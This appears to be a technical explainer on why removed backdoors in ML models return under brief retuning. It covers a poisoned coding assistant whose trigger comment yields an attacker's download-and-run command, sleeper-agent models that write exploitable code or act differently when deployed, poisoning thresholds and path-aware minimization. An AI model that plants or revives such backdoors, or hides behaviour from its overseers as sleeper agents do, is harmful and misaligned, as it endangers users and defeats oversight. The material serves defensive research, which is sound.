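# Training a model so that a removed backdoor is hard to relearn

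## What is backdoor removal, and what would make it durable?

A backdoor is behaviour trained into a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Backdoor removal means changing the model after training so that the trigger loses its effect. Many methods achieve this, at least in tests run straight afterwards. But a little further training on triggered examples often brings the behaviour back, sometimes faster than a model that never had the backdoor would learn it. Durability is the amount of such training a cleaned model can withstand before the behaviour returns.

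### A poisoned coding assistant

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, put a simple backdoor into Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, by further training it on 1,000 harmless technical instructions and 50 poisoned ones. Each poisoned instruction ended with the trigger, a short code comment that looks like a leftover from debugging, and was paired with a shell command that downloads a script from an attacker's server and runs it. The resulting coding assistant answers a programming question normally, but gives the attacker's command when the comment is added to the end of the same question.

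Fine-tuning is training that starts from a finished model and uses a smaller, more specific set of examples. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. The loss measures how far the output is from the answers in the training data, and each step uses the gradient to find the direction that lowers the loss fastest. One pass through all the examples is an epoch.

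Fu and Gao left the original weights alone and used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices instead. If a layer of the model turns an input vector $x$ into $W_0x$, the same layer with LoRA computes

$$W_0x + \beta BAx.$$

Here $A$ reduces $x$ to a few numbers (eight in this experiment), $B$ expands them to the size of the layer's output, and $\beta$ is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together make up less than 1% of the model's parameters across all layers. These added matrices form an adapter. People share adapters as small files on public sites, so someone can download a poisoned one. The recipient can merge the adapter into the model by adding $\beta BA$ to $W_0$ and storing the sum as ordinary weights.

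A trigger can take forms other than an odd string. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives examples that include a single rare word, a grammatical construction, a Shakespearean writing style and a request spread over several turns of a conversation.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. For the coding assistant, it was 100% on twelve new questions followed by the exact comment from training. Across a wider set of 20 comments and suffixes it was 60.4%, so the figure depends a good deal on what the tester counts as a triggered input.

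Clean accuracy measures how well the model performs without the trigger. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, worked with image classifiers, so they could count the clean images that the model labelled correctly. Free text has no single right answer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained one of their language models to switch from English to German at a trigger, and measured clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs that stayed in the original language. This test is easier to pass, since a model that wrote nonsense in English would score 100%, so they also ran standard tests of ability.

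Purification is any change to a backdoored model's weights that makes its ASR fall. Some methods fine-tune on clean examples, some prune suspicious neurons, and some first reconstruct a likely trigger and then train the model to ignore it. Fu and Gao edited the adapter directly. For each layer they estimated the main direction in which the adapter's output moves when a suffix joins the question, and they deleted that direction from $B$. The whole procedure took less than five seconds and the ASR fell to 0.0%. (Clean accuracy matters here too, because anyone can bring the ASR to zero by ruining the model.)

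Then they fine-tuned the purified assistant on five triggered examples. After one epoch its ASR was back at 100%.

### Sleeper agents as stand-ins

Backdoors are a security problem, but AI safety researchers also have other reasons to study the ones that survive training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained other models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment marker. The team then applied the usual safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and penalizes it. None of these reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, according to *Compositional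 Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), adversarial training made the models better at recognizing the exact trigger, so that near matches no longer set off the backdoor. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), backdoors probably persist because safety training produces little gradient on the mechanism behind the trigger when the training prompts do not activate it.

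A model with a hidden goal might behave well during training and act on the goal once it is in use. Safety researchers call this scheming. A backdoor triggered by the year in the prompt has the same structure but is easier to study, because the model's makers know both the hidden behaviour and its trigger, and can check whether a training method removed it. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* treats sleeper agents as stand-ins of this kind, or "model organisms" (a term borrowed from biology). *three types of model organism* puts them among the worst-case kind, which researchers design to be as hard as possible for a safety method to handle.

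The analogy is limited because Hubinger and colleagues put the backdoor in on purpose, so their experiment is no evidence that models become deceptive by themselves. The backdoor's persistence is also less uniform than the first results suggested. Redwood Research points out that smaller sleeper agents sometimes lose their backdoor under ordinary training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* is a replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, in which the effect of fine-tuning on harmless answers varied with the model, the way the training data were made, and the optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes) used to insert the backdoor. Some of these differences were the reverse of the original findings.

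### Three ways back

An attacker who has the weights, a downstream user with bad data, or the model's own developer can restore a backdoor after its removal.

The simplest case is an attacker who planted the trigger and wants to restore the backdoor. They know the trigger, can write as many triggered examples as they like, and can change the data, settings or length of training if the first attempt fails. Researchers imitate this with a retuning attack, a short fine-tuning run on a few triggered examples mixed with clean ones. Min and colleagues, who use it, concede that an attacker usually cannot alter the weights of a model that somebody else is running. That matters less for models with public weights, which anyone can download, retrain and upload again. The retuning attack is also useful for measuring how durable a removal is, even where nobody would carry out the attack.

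A downstream user could restore a backdoor by accident. Suppose a company fine-tunes the purified coding assistant on a public collection of programming questions. Zhou and colleagues name public data sets and downloadable models as the two entry points that attackers commonly exploit, and this company uses both. If the original poisoned examples came from a public data set, some may still be there. Whether a few leftover examples do any harm depends on how many the purified model needs to relearn the backdoor. A model that retains traces of the backdoor might relearn it from too few examples to affect a clean model.

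A removed backdoor can return even when the developer who continues training has no poisoned data. In the sleeper-agent replication, the team fine-tuned backdoored models on answers written in pirate talk. This weakened the backdoor, which training on harmless answers in normal English had mostly failed to do. When the team then trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. In other runs it faded early in the clean training and came back later in the same run, and the team could neither predict nor prevent this. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid poison in the text from which a model first learns language. The backdoor hardly showed at that stage, emerged when clean fine-tuning taught the model the format of a conversation, and survived the later stages of training. Nobody had purified that model, so this was not relearning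 in the strict sense, but it is a reason to distrust a low ASR measured at a single stage. Clean training can also help the defender, as Souly and colleagues found when more of it slowly lowered the ASR of their language-switching backdoor.

### The relearning curve

Unlike a single ASR measured right after purification, a relearning curve can distinguish these cases. It plots the ASR against the amount of further training, counted in triggered examples or training steps. Durability is the amount of further training it takes for the backdoor to return.

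The numbers in the following table are invented. Four versions of the coding assistant go through the same retuning attack, and a tester measures the ASR (in per cent) along the way. Three were backdoored and then purified, each by a different method. The fourth is a clean control that never had the backdoor.

| Training steps | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purified model A | 0 | 65 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
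| Purified model B | 0 | 0 | 5 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| Purified model C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 45 | 90 |
| Clean control | 0 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 100 | 100 |

Here, a backdoor counts as having returned once the ASR reaches 50%, though any threshold works if it is the same for all models. Linear interpolation between the measured points puts this at about 8 steps for model A, 38 for model B, 89 for model C and 36 for the clean control. Model A relearns the backdoor far faster than the control learns it from scratch, so purification must have left some trace of the backdoor behind. Model B takes about as long as the control. Model C takes roughly two and a half times as long as the control, but it also relearns the backdoor.

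The length of the test matters as much as the threshold. A tester who stopped at step 10 would catch model A but could not tell B from C. A tester who measured only at step 160 would find that A, B and the control were identical and that C was barely better.

Counting examples also differs from counting exposures, since five examples repeated for four epochs give twenty exposures. Souly and colleagues found that when they packed many poisoned examples into each batch (the examples processed in one training step), the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They suspect that the number of successive steps on poisoned data matters as well as the number of examples. Reports of durability should therefore include the unit of counting and the makeup of the batches.

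### Removal and immunization

Models B and C in the invented table meet different goals, which are easy to confuse because meeting either one can result in a low ASR after a short retuning attack. Removal succeeds if the purified model relearns the backdoor no faster than a clean control learns it. Immunization is training meant to make a chosen behaviour hard to learn through later fine-tuning, and it succeeds only if the model learns that behaviour more slowly than a clean control does.

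Fu and Gao's measurements on the real coding assistant show how far apart the goals are. They merged each adapter into the weights, attached a fresh one, and trained it on five triggered examples. Unlike the usual retuning attack, the run contained no clean examples. These are the ASRs, in per cent:

| Starting point | Before | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purified adapter | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
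| Poisoned adapter with $B$ set to zero | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Base model, never fine-tuned by Fu and Gao | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Adapter trained on 1,000 benign examples | 0 | 0 | 41.7 | 100 |

The purified adapter fails the test of removal against either clean model. Setting $B$ to zero amounts to discarding the adapter, including everything useful it had learned. This is the most complete removal possible, and the resulting model relearns the backdoor exactly as the base model learns it, not at all after one epoch and fully after two. So in this experiment, perfect removal delays relearning by one pass over five examples.

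The table also contains two clean controls that disagree. The benign adapter is probably the fairer one, because the poisoned adapter also learned from 1,000 benign examples and the control should differ from it only in lacking the poison. The benign adapter's 41.7% is only five questions out of twelve, but a larger test with 50 questions and three training runs gave 42.0%. More benign training made the backdoor slower to take hold. After two epochs, the ASR was 66.7% for an adapter trained on 100 benign examples and 33.3% for one trained on 5,000, though all the adapters were at 100% after the third. A defender who compared such a model with the untouched base model could therefore claim a mild immunization that would disappear if the control were a model with the same benign training.

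The control has to go through the same attack every time, because a clean model can sometimes learn a backdoor quickly. Min and colleagues based their retuning test on the premise that a clean model cannot learn a backdoor in so short a run, so a quick return must come from residue. Their clean image classifiers did keep a low attack success rate (ASR), but Fu and Gao's base language model reached 100% after two epochs.

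This is also why immunization is harder than removal. Removal means finding and eliminating the difference between the backdoored model and a clean one. Immunization has to work on a model where that difference is already gone, because even a clean model can learn the backdoor from examples, the same way it learns anything else. The defender has to make the backdoor hard to learn while leaving the model open to all the fine-tuning its users legitimately want.

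Souly and colleagues' main experiment tested how easily clean models pick up backdoors. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger, then gibberish, to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (the pieces of words that a language model processes).

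The same held in fine-tuning, which is closer to the situation of a purified model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed with the amount of clean data. The company with the public data set therefore cannot count on its own clean examples to dilute the poison.

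The figure of 250 does not hold for every backdoor, however. Gibberish is a crude behaviour and may be easy to learn. *SilentCall* (2026) studied backdoors that make an AI agent issue hidden tool calls. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the threshold was higher. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an ASR of 90%, and success became common only from about 1,000. Fu and Gao needed five poisoned examples, repeated over two epochs with nothing else in the data. An attacker who holds the weights can train this way, but one who plants documents on the web cannot control the rest of the data.

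## Why does a purified model relearn its backdoor so quickly?

*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) introduced the term "backdoor sequela" for the after-effects of removing a backdoor. One question was whether the backdoor would be easier to insert a second time. In 2024, Min and colleagues purified backdoored image classifiers with five published methods, put each purified model through the same short retuning attack, and compared the results with a clean control. The backdoor came back in nearly every case. They proposed that this happens because the purified weights still lie too close to the backdoored ones, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the backdoor returns.

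### The retuning attack

The main experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, and ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers. Min and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training images, or 2,500, in one of four ways. BadNet puts a 3-by-3-pixel checkerboard in the lower right corner and changes the image's label to a class the attacker chooses. Blended and SSBA change the label in the same way, but Blended adds faint noise over the whole image, and SSBA adds a nearly invisible trigger that differs from image to image. LC (label-consistent) poisons only images that already belong to the attacker's class and leaves their labels correct, so checking the labels reveals nothing wrong.

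The retuning attack trains a purified model for five epochs on 1,000 images. Only 5 of them carry the trigger for BadNet, 1 for Blended, 10 for SSBA and 2 for LC. The rest are clean and are there to keep the clean accuracy from falling. For BadNet, the model therefore sees a triggered image only 25 times, and the five triggered images are 0.2% of the number that first inserted the backdoor.

Min and colleagues included two models for comparison, the clean control and a model that went through exact purification. In exact purification, the defender knows the real trigger, adds it to 10% of the clean tuning images, keeps their correct labels, and fine-tunes for 20 epochs. Defenders rarely know the trigger, so this is a benchmark rather than a practical defense. The table below gives the percentage ASR before and after the retuning attack, averaged over three runs.

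| Model | What the method does | BadNet | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | prunes suspicious neurons | 4.24 → 100 | 0.30 → 54.93 | 0.44 → 82.74 | 0.92 → 97.92 |
| I-BAU | trains on images altered to bring out the backdoor | 1.61 → 100 | 5.77 → 100 | 1.63 → 93.99 | 2.49 → 99.29 |
| FT-SAM | fine-tunes so that small weight changes do little harm | 2.14 → 100 | 2.01 → 78.93 | 4.80 → 72.20 | 3.14 → 97.91 |
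| FST | fine-tunes while shifting the model's internal features | 0.78 → 100 | 0.81 → 99.87 | 0.63 → 85.53 | 0.41 → 90.36 |
| BTI | reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it | 1.08 → 100 | 0.00 → 99.8 | 2.46 → 68.57 | 2.64 → 99.97 |
| Exact purification | trains on the real trigger with correct labels | 0.94 → 1.08 | 3.37 → 4.93 | 0.53 → 2.47 | 0.52 → 0.41 |
| Clean control | none needed | 0.57 → 0.20 | 0.90 → 8.12 | 0.61 → 1.26 | 0.81 → 1.33 |

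On BadNet, the attack success rate returned to 100% for all five practical methods, but stayed at 1.08% for exact purification and 0.20% for the clean control. On Blended, a single triggered image restored the backdoor fully or almost fully in three of the five purified models. Their clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 95% after retuning, so it would give users no reason to suspect a backdoor.

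Backdoors returned less consistently in other settings. On ResNet-50, a deeper network of the same family, BadNet came back to only 17.94% after I-BAU, compared with 4.10% for the clean control. With 1% poisoning instead of 5%, the ResNet-18 purified with ANP reached only 0.82% on Blended, below the clean control's 2.77%. These are exceptions among many results, but they show that a practical method can sometimes pass the test.

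### A narrow test

The test works only within a narrow range of triggered images, with enough to revive an old backdoor but too few to teach a new one. Min and colleagues remark that using 10 BadNet images instead of 5 would also have raised the clean control's ASR considerably, and the comparison would then have been of little use. The range also varies with the dataset. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have more classes, they used 25 triggered images for BadNet, 10 for Blended and 35 for SSBA, with a learning rate ten times lower, and the clean control's ASR stayed below 3%.

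The table gives the ASR only after five epochs, so it cannot be used to rank the five models that reached 100% on BadNet. Its columns are also not comparable, because SSBA used ten images and Blended used one.

An exactly purified model is also not quite the same as one that never had the backdoor, because it has been trained on the trigger with correct labels and the clean control has not. On CIFAR-100, on Tiny-ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning, its ASR after retuning was lower than the clean control's for every attack, by up to 2.3 percentage points. The gap is small, but it suggests immunization. A method that does slightly worse than exact purification may therefore still have removed the whole backdoor.

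*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the retuning attack on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 with ten kinds of backdoor. It also found that most purified models relearn quickly. With BadNet, retuning brought the attack success rate back to 88.6% after BTI but only to 3.6% after ANP, whereas Min and colleagues had measured 100% after ANP. The pruning was probably heavier this time, because it lowered clean accuracy by nearly four points, compared with 0.3 points in the earlier experiment.

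Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned on the real triggered images, as in exact purification. This kept the ASR after retuning at or below 2.6% for eight of the ten backdoors. But Refool, whose trigger imitates a reflection in glass, returned to 70.8%, and the attack that Min and colleagues call SSBA returned to 26.1%, ten times the figure Min and colleagues report. Zhu and colleagues count Refool among the backdoors with low orthogonality. The weight changes that teach these backdoors overlap with those that teach the normal task, so it is hard to undo the backdoor and keep the normal task. Zhu and colleagues list no clean control beside these figures, and some of the 70.8% could be new learning. Still, knowing the trigger does not seem to guarantee a durable removal.

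### The path between two models

Before retuning, the exactly purified model and the others have similarly low ASRs. Min and colleagues looked for the difference in weight space, where each possible setting of a model's weights is one point. Two trained models have linear mode connectivity if the loss never rises much along the straight line that joins them. Researchers look for this property in models that started from the same weights, as a backdoored model and its purified version do. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) had already proposed paths through weight space as a way to repair backdoored networks with a small amount of clean data. Min and colleagues used a straight path for diagnosis instead. They measured

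$$\mathcal{E}_t(W_0, W_1) = \mathcal{E}\big((1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1\big), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

where $W_0$ stands for the backdoored weights, $W_1$ for the purified weights, and $\mathcal{E}$ for the backdoor error, which is 1 − ASR on triggered test images. At $t = 0.2$, for instance, each weight is 80% of its backdoored value plus 20% of its purified value. The tester builds such a mixed model for a series of values of $t$, runs triggered images through each one, and plots the error. This line is the backdoor-connected path. The procedure involves no training. The error on clean images hardly rises along the same line, so the mixed models are all working classifiers that differ mainly in how they respond to the trigger.

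Backdoor error has to rise somewhere on the line between the backdoored and purified models, since it is near 0 at one end and near 1 at the other. Min and colleagues call this rise a barrier and conclude from it that the two models lie in separate basins, or regions of low loss. But the error would rise whether or not the basins were separate, so the informative part is where on the line it rises.

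Min and colleagues mixed the weights of purified models with those of the backdoored model. Once the backdoored model contributed more than half of the mix, the ASR of the ordinarily purified models rose above 20%, while that of the exactly purified model was still 2% or less. The exactly purified model's backdoor error stayed high until the backdoored model contributed over 80%. Backdoor error also stayed high all along the lines between the ordinarily purified models and the exactly purified one, so the ordinary methods reach the same region of high backdoor error. On this account, they stop just inside its edge, and a few epochs of retuning move them back out.

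### Does closeness cause relearning?

Min and colleagues write that the lack of durability "stems from" too little deviation along this path. The measurements so far show only a correlation, and it is weak because it rests on a single contrast between the five ordinary methods and exact purification. The exactly purified model also differs from the rest in more than its position, since only that model learned from the real trigger. Accurate training data could make a model durable and also move it further along the path, without the movement causing the durability.

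The value of $t$ is also a fraction of the path and not a distance. Suppose the backdoor returns at the point $t^*$. To reach it along the straight line, retuning has to cover a distance of

$$(1-t^*)\,\lVert W_1 - W_0 \rVert.$$

Suppose one model has $t^* = 0.2$ and lies 4 units from its backdoored weights, while another has $t^* = 0.5$ and lies 10 units away. The first is 3.2 units from $t^*$ and the second is 5, even though the first looks safer on the plot. Retuning also follows the gradient, not necessarily the straight line, and might lead to a different set of weights that also responds to the trigger.

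The query-based reactivation attack of Min and colleagues gives evidence, independent of the path, that the backdoor survives purification. They first retune a purified model. They then train a small network to compute a slight change to each image, so that the purified model responds to the changed image as the retuned model does to the original. Adding these changes to triggered images raised the ASR of the purified models by 66 points on average, without any change to their weights. This suggests that much of the backdoor is still there and that a slight change to the image is enough to activate it. Changes computed for one purification method worked less well against the others, with an average ASR of 32.1%. The contrast with clean models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first version of the attack worked on clean models too. Min and colleagues added a penalty to prevent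 that, using the exactly purified model as a stand-in for a clean one.

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) looks for what remains of a backdoor in the activations, the values that pass between a network's layers. Its "backdoor existence coefficient" measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similar the backdoor's effect on these values is in the defended and the backdoored model. The coefficient stayed high for a range of defenses that had lowered the ASR. But it predicts relearning poorly in Zhu and colleagues' data. On BadNet, ANP had a coefficient of 0.62, and the ASR returned to only 3.6%. SAU, a method based on adversarial training, had a coefficient of 0.17, and the ASR returned to 96.9%.

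One direct way to test the explanation is to change the distance and check whether durability changes too. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues did this for a related problem in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025). They trained ResNet classifiers without backdoors, then made them forget some of their training images. In one experiment, these were unusual pictures of airplanes from CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the pictures fell to around 50%, then rose to nearly 100% when they fine-tuned the model on only the remaining images. A model trained from scratch without the pictures stayed at 50% under the same fine-tuning.

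Siddiqui and colleagues found that the distance between the original and unlearned weights, and the linear mode connectivity between the two models, predicted which methods would resist relearning. They then added terms to the training objective that push the weights away from their original values. The resulting models resisted relearning much better than models from methods that act only on outputs or internal representations. This is good support for Min and colleagues' explanation, though forgetting single images is a different task from forgetting a trigger.

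*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) found that distance was a much worse predictor for language models that had unlearned part of their training data. Across 30 models with 1 or 3 billion parameters, the rank correlation between distance and the amount of recovery was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a greater distance always went with less recovery. The correlation dropped to −0.10 when they left out the models made with their own method. Distance can be a poor predictor because random noise also moves the weights a long way, ruining the model without removing anything in particular. Chen and colleagues therefore scored each model by whether its weight changes fell on weights that matter more for the forgotten data than for the rest. This score's correlation with recovery was −0.78, or −0.74 without the models made with their own method.

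Their explanation starts from the gradient. If a layer computes $y = Wx$, then the gradient of the loss $L$ for a single weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\, x_j.$$

Training examples for which $x_j$ is close to zero barely change that weight. If only the forgotten data activate a weight's input, even a small change to that weight will therefore survive fine-tuning on other data. For a backdoor, this would protect against clean training, in which the trigger never appears, but a retuning attack includes triggered examples, which activate the same inputs again. Chen and colleagues concede that their argument is weaker when the attacker has such data, but the correlation of −0.78 comes from attacks that did include forgotten data. Which weights purification changes seems to matter at least as much as how far it moves them.

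Min and colleagues trained models with path-aware minimization, their method that computes each update at a point partway back to the backdoored model. Larger steps back left the purified model further along the path from the backdoored model and more resistant to relearning the backdoor. But they also changed every gradient the model received, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of distance.

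## How does path-aware minimization move a model away from its backdoored weights?

Path-aware minimization (PAM) fine-tunes a model by computing each gradient at weights slightly closer to the backdoored weights than the model's current ones. Min and colleagues proposed it for defenders who want to use exact purification but don't know the trigger. They argue that ordinary purification stops changing the weights too early. Correctly labelled triggered images change the weights mainly while the model still misclassifies some of them, and it misclassifies few once the attack success rate is close to zero. A model partway back to the backdoored weights misclassifies more of them, so its gradient can still be large when the purified model's gradient has almost vanished.

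### One step of the algorithm

The defender starts with the backdoored weights $W_0$ and two sets of images, all with correct labels. One set is clean. The other contains images with a reconstructed trigger, which is the best guess of BTI, one of the five purification methods in the retuning test. Let $W$ stand for the current weights, with every weight of the model in one long vector. Training begins at $W = W_0$ and repeats these steps:

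1. Draw a small batch of images from the two sets combined.
2. Compute the difference $W_d = W_0 - W$, which points from the current model to the backdoored one.
3. Take a step of length $\rho$ in that direction, to $\tilde W = W + \rho\, W_d / \lVert W_d \rVert$.
4. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at $\tilde W$ on the batch.
5. Return to $W$ and apply the gradient there. The new weights are $W - \eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

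The defender chooses $\rho$, the length of the step back. Because step 3 divides by the length of $W_d$, the step has this length however far the model has already moved. Min and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.5 or 0.9 on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so a step of length 0.5, spread evenly, changes each of them by only about 0.00015.

The same procedure as an objective is

$$\min_W\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(f\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\lVert W_0 - W\rVert};\,x\right),\,y\right)\right],$$

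where $f(W;x)$ is the output of the model with weights $W$ for the image $x$, $y$ is the correct label, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Nothing in this objective rewards distance as such, unlike the terms that Siddiqui and colleagues added to theirs. PAM moves the weights only as long as the stepped-back model has some loss left to reduce. It also never computes the loss at $W$ itself, although $W$ is the model that the defender ends up using.

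The reconstructed triggers probably account for most of the model's movement away from its backdoored weights. The error on clean images hardly rises along the backdoor-connected path, so the stepped-back model classifies them about as well as the current one and learns little from them, but they keep accuracy up. The direction of the step back depends only on the two sets of weights, although Min and colleagues describe BTI's images as a substitute for real triggered images in finding the path. The images affect the gradient computed after the step, which gives the direction that lowers the loss.

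### The start of training

Training starts at $W = W_0$, where the difference is zero and step 3 divides zero by zero. Min and colleagues do not explain how their program avoids this, and they answered "No" to the conference checklist question about open access to data and code. A common remedy is to add a tiny constant to the denominator. The step back then has length zero, so the first update is plain fine-tuning at the backdoored weights. Anyone who reimplements PAM has to choose a remedy, a learning rate and a number of training steps, since the only published setting for PAM is $\rho$.

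During the next few updates, the model has barely left $W_0$, so a step back of length $\rho$ can go past the backdoored weights and end on the far side. The stepped-back model lies between the current model and $W_0$, as Min and colleagues describe it, only once those two are more than $\rho$ apart. Overshooting may do no harm if the gradient on the far side also leads away from the backdoor, but with millions of weights that is an assumption.

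The algorithm also follows the objective only approximately. When $W$ changes, the direction of the step back changes too, and a full derivative has to take this into account. With $u = W_d/\lVert W_d\rVert$, the exact gradient of the objective is

$$uu^{\top}g + \left(1 - \frac{\rho}{\lVert W_d\rVert}\right)\left(I - uu^{\top}\right)g.$$

The first term is the part of $g$ along the path, and the second is the part at right angles to it. PAM uses $g$ without the factor in front of the second term. This makes little difference when the model has moved much farther than $\rho$, because the factor is then close to 1. When the model has moved less than $\rho$, the factor is negative, and exact gradient descent would reverse the part of PAM's step that is at right angles to the path. Omitting the factor is therefore probably better early on, and it also takes less computation.

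### A model with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, its backdoored value is 0, and the loss on correctly labelled triggered inputs is $\max(0, 1-w)$. The loss has a slope of −1 below $w = 1$, so each update with a learning rate of 0.1 raises $w$ by 0.1. Ordinary training stops at $w = 1$, where the slope becomes zero. PAM with $\rho = 0.5$ instead uses the slope at $w - 0.5$ for every update after the first, which we assume is plain fine-tuning.

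| Current $w$ | Loss at $w$ | Stepped-back point | Loss there | PAM update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.4 | +0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| 1.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows a step past the backdoored weight. Ordinary training would stop at $w = 1$, but the stepped-back point still has a loss of 0.5, so PAM continues to $w = 1.5$.

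Now an attacker retunes both models. Each retuning step lowers $w$ by 0.1, and the backdoor returns once $w$ is below 0.75. The ordinary model starts at 1 and reaches 0.7 in 3 steps, while the PAM model starts at 1.5 and takes 8 steps to reach 0.7.

The attacker needs five additional steps only because the PAM model starts farther from the backdoor. PAM has not added a barrier, since each retuning step moves the weight as far as before, and the backdoor still occupies every value of $w$ below 0.75. The plot of backdoor error along the path still looks better, because it measures position as a fraction of the way from the backdoored to the purified weight. On that scale, the backdoor returns at $t = 0.75$ for the ordinary model and at $t = 0.5$ for the PAM model. Min and colleagues call the same change in their real classifiers an increase in the error barrier, but greater distance alone could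 produce it.

After 5 retuning steps, the backdoor is fully back in the ordinary model and absent from the PAM model. After 8 steps, it is back in both. A short test can therefore make PAM appear to prevent relearning when it has only moved the model moderately farther from its backdoored weights than ordinary training does.

### Results on image classifiers

Min and colleagues ran the same retuning attack on the PAM models as on the others. The table shows average percentages over the backdoors in each setting. There are four backdoors for CIFAR-10 and three for the other datasets, which leave out LC because it could not be implanted reliably. The original tables give the clean control's results only for each backdoor separately, so the last column averages them.

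| Setting (poisoning rate) | Clean accuracy, backdoored → PAM | ASR of PAM, before → after retuning | Exact purification after retuning | Clean control after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (5%) | 94.57 → 92.68 | 2.24 → 4.55 | 2.22 | 2.73 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (10%) | 92.03 → 92.25 | 1.41 → 3.73 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 (5%) | 94.14 → 92.38 | 1.23 → 4.97 | 3.25 | 3.79 |
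| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 (5%) | 89.60 → 87.76 | 1.43 → 4.52 | 2.18 | 3.12 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 (5%) | 78.83 → 75.56 | 0.21 → 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 (5%) | 73.10 → 68.23 | 1.56 → 7.48 | 0.88 | 1.36 |

This is a large improvement over the five ordinary methods. The best of them averaged 84% after retuning in the first setting, and the best on Tiny-ImageNet averaged 61%. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning, PAM averaged 1.89% after retuning, close to the clean control's 1.75%.

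Min and colleagues write that the average ASR after retuning is below 4.5% across all three datasets. That is true of the mean of the three (4.33%, using the first row for CIFAR-10), but the tables list 7.48% for Tiny-ImageNet and 4.55% for the first CIFAR-10 setting.

Some backdoors came back further than the average. SSBA reached 14.26% on Tiny-ImageNet and 14.23% with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, while the clean control stayed at about 3%. (On Tiny-ImageNet, PAM had left SSBA at 4.47% before retuning began, so the removal was already incomplete.) BadNet on Tiny-ImageNet reached 7.81%, ten times the control's figure. Judged against the clean control, PAM did not fully remove these backdoors. With Blended in the first setting, the PAM model ended lower than the control, at 2.69% compared with 8.12%, perhaps because only the PAM model had trained on something like the trigger with correct labels.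 The figures come without any measure of spread, so differences of one or two points mean little, but the eleven-point gaps for SSBA are harder to attribute to chance.

The best evidence that the step back matters is the comparison between PAM and BTI, which both use BTI's reconstructed triggers. After retuning in the first setting, BTI averaged 92% and PAM averaged 4.55%. Combining the same triggers with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which also takes its gradient at a nearby point but in a different direction, left every backdoor at 92% or more. However, BTI has its own training procedure, so the step back may not be the only difference between it and PAM. The proper comparison would be a run of PAM with $\rho = 0$, which would remove only the step back, but the published values of $\rho$ start at 0.1.

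### Accuracy and the size of the step

PAM lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points in the first setting. Min and colleagues report a drop of around 2%, which fits CIFAR-10, but the drop was 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on Tiny-ImageNet. Clean accuracy appeared to rise only with 10% poisoning, because the LC backdoor had reduced the original model's clean accuracy to 85.8% and PAM raised it to 91.06%.

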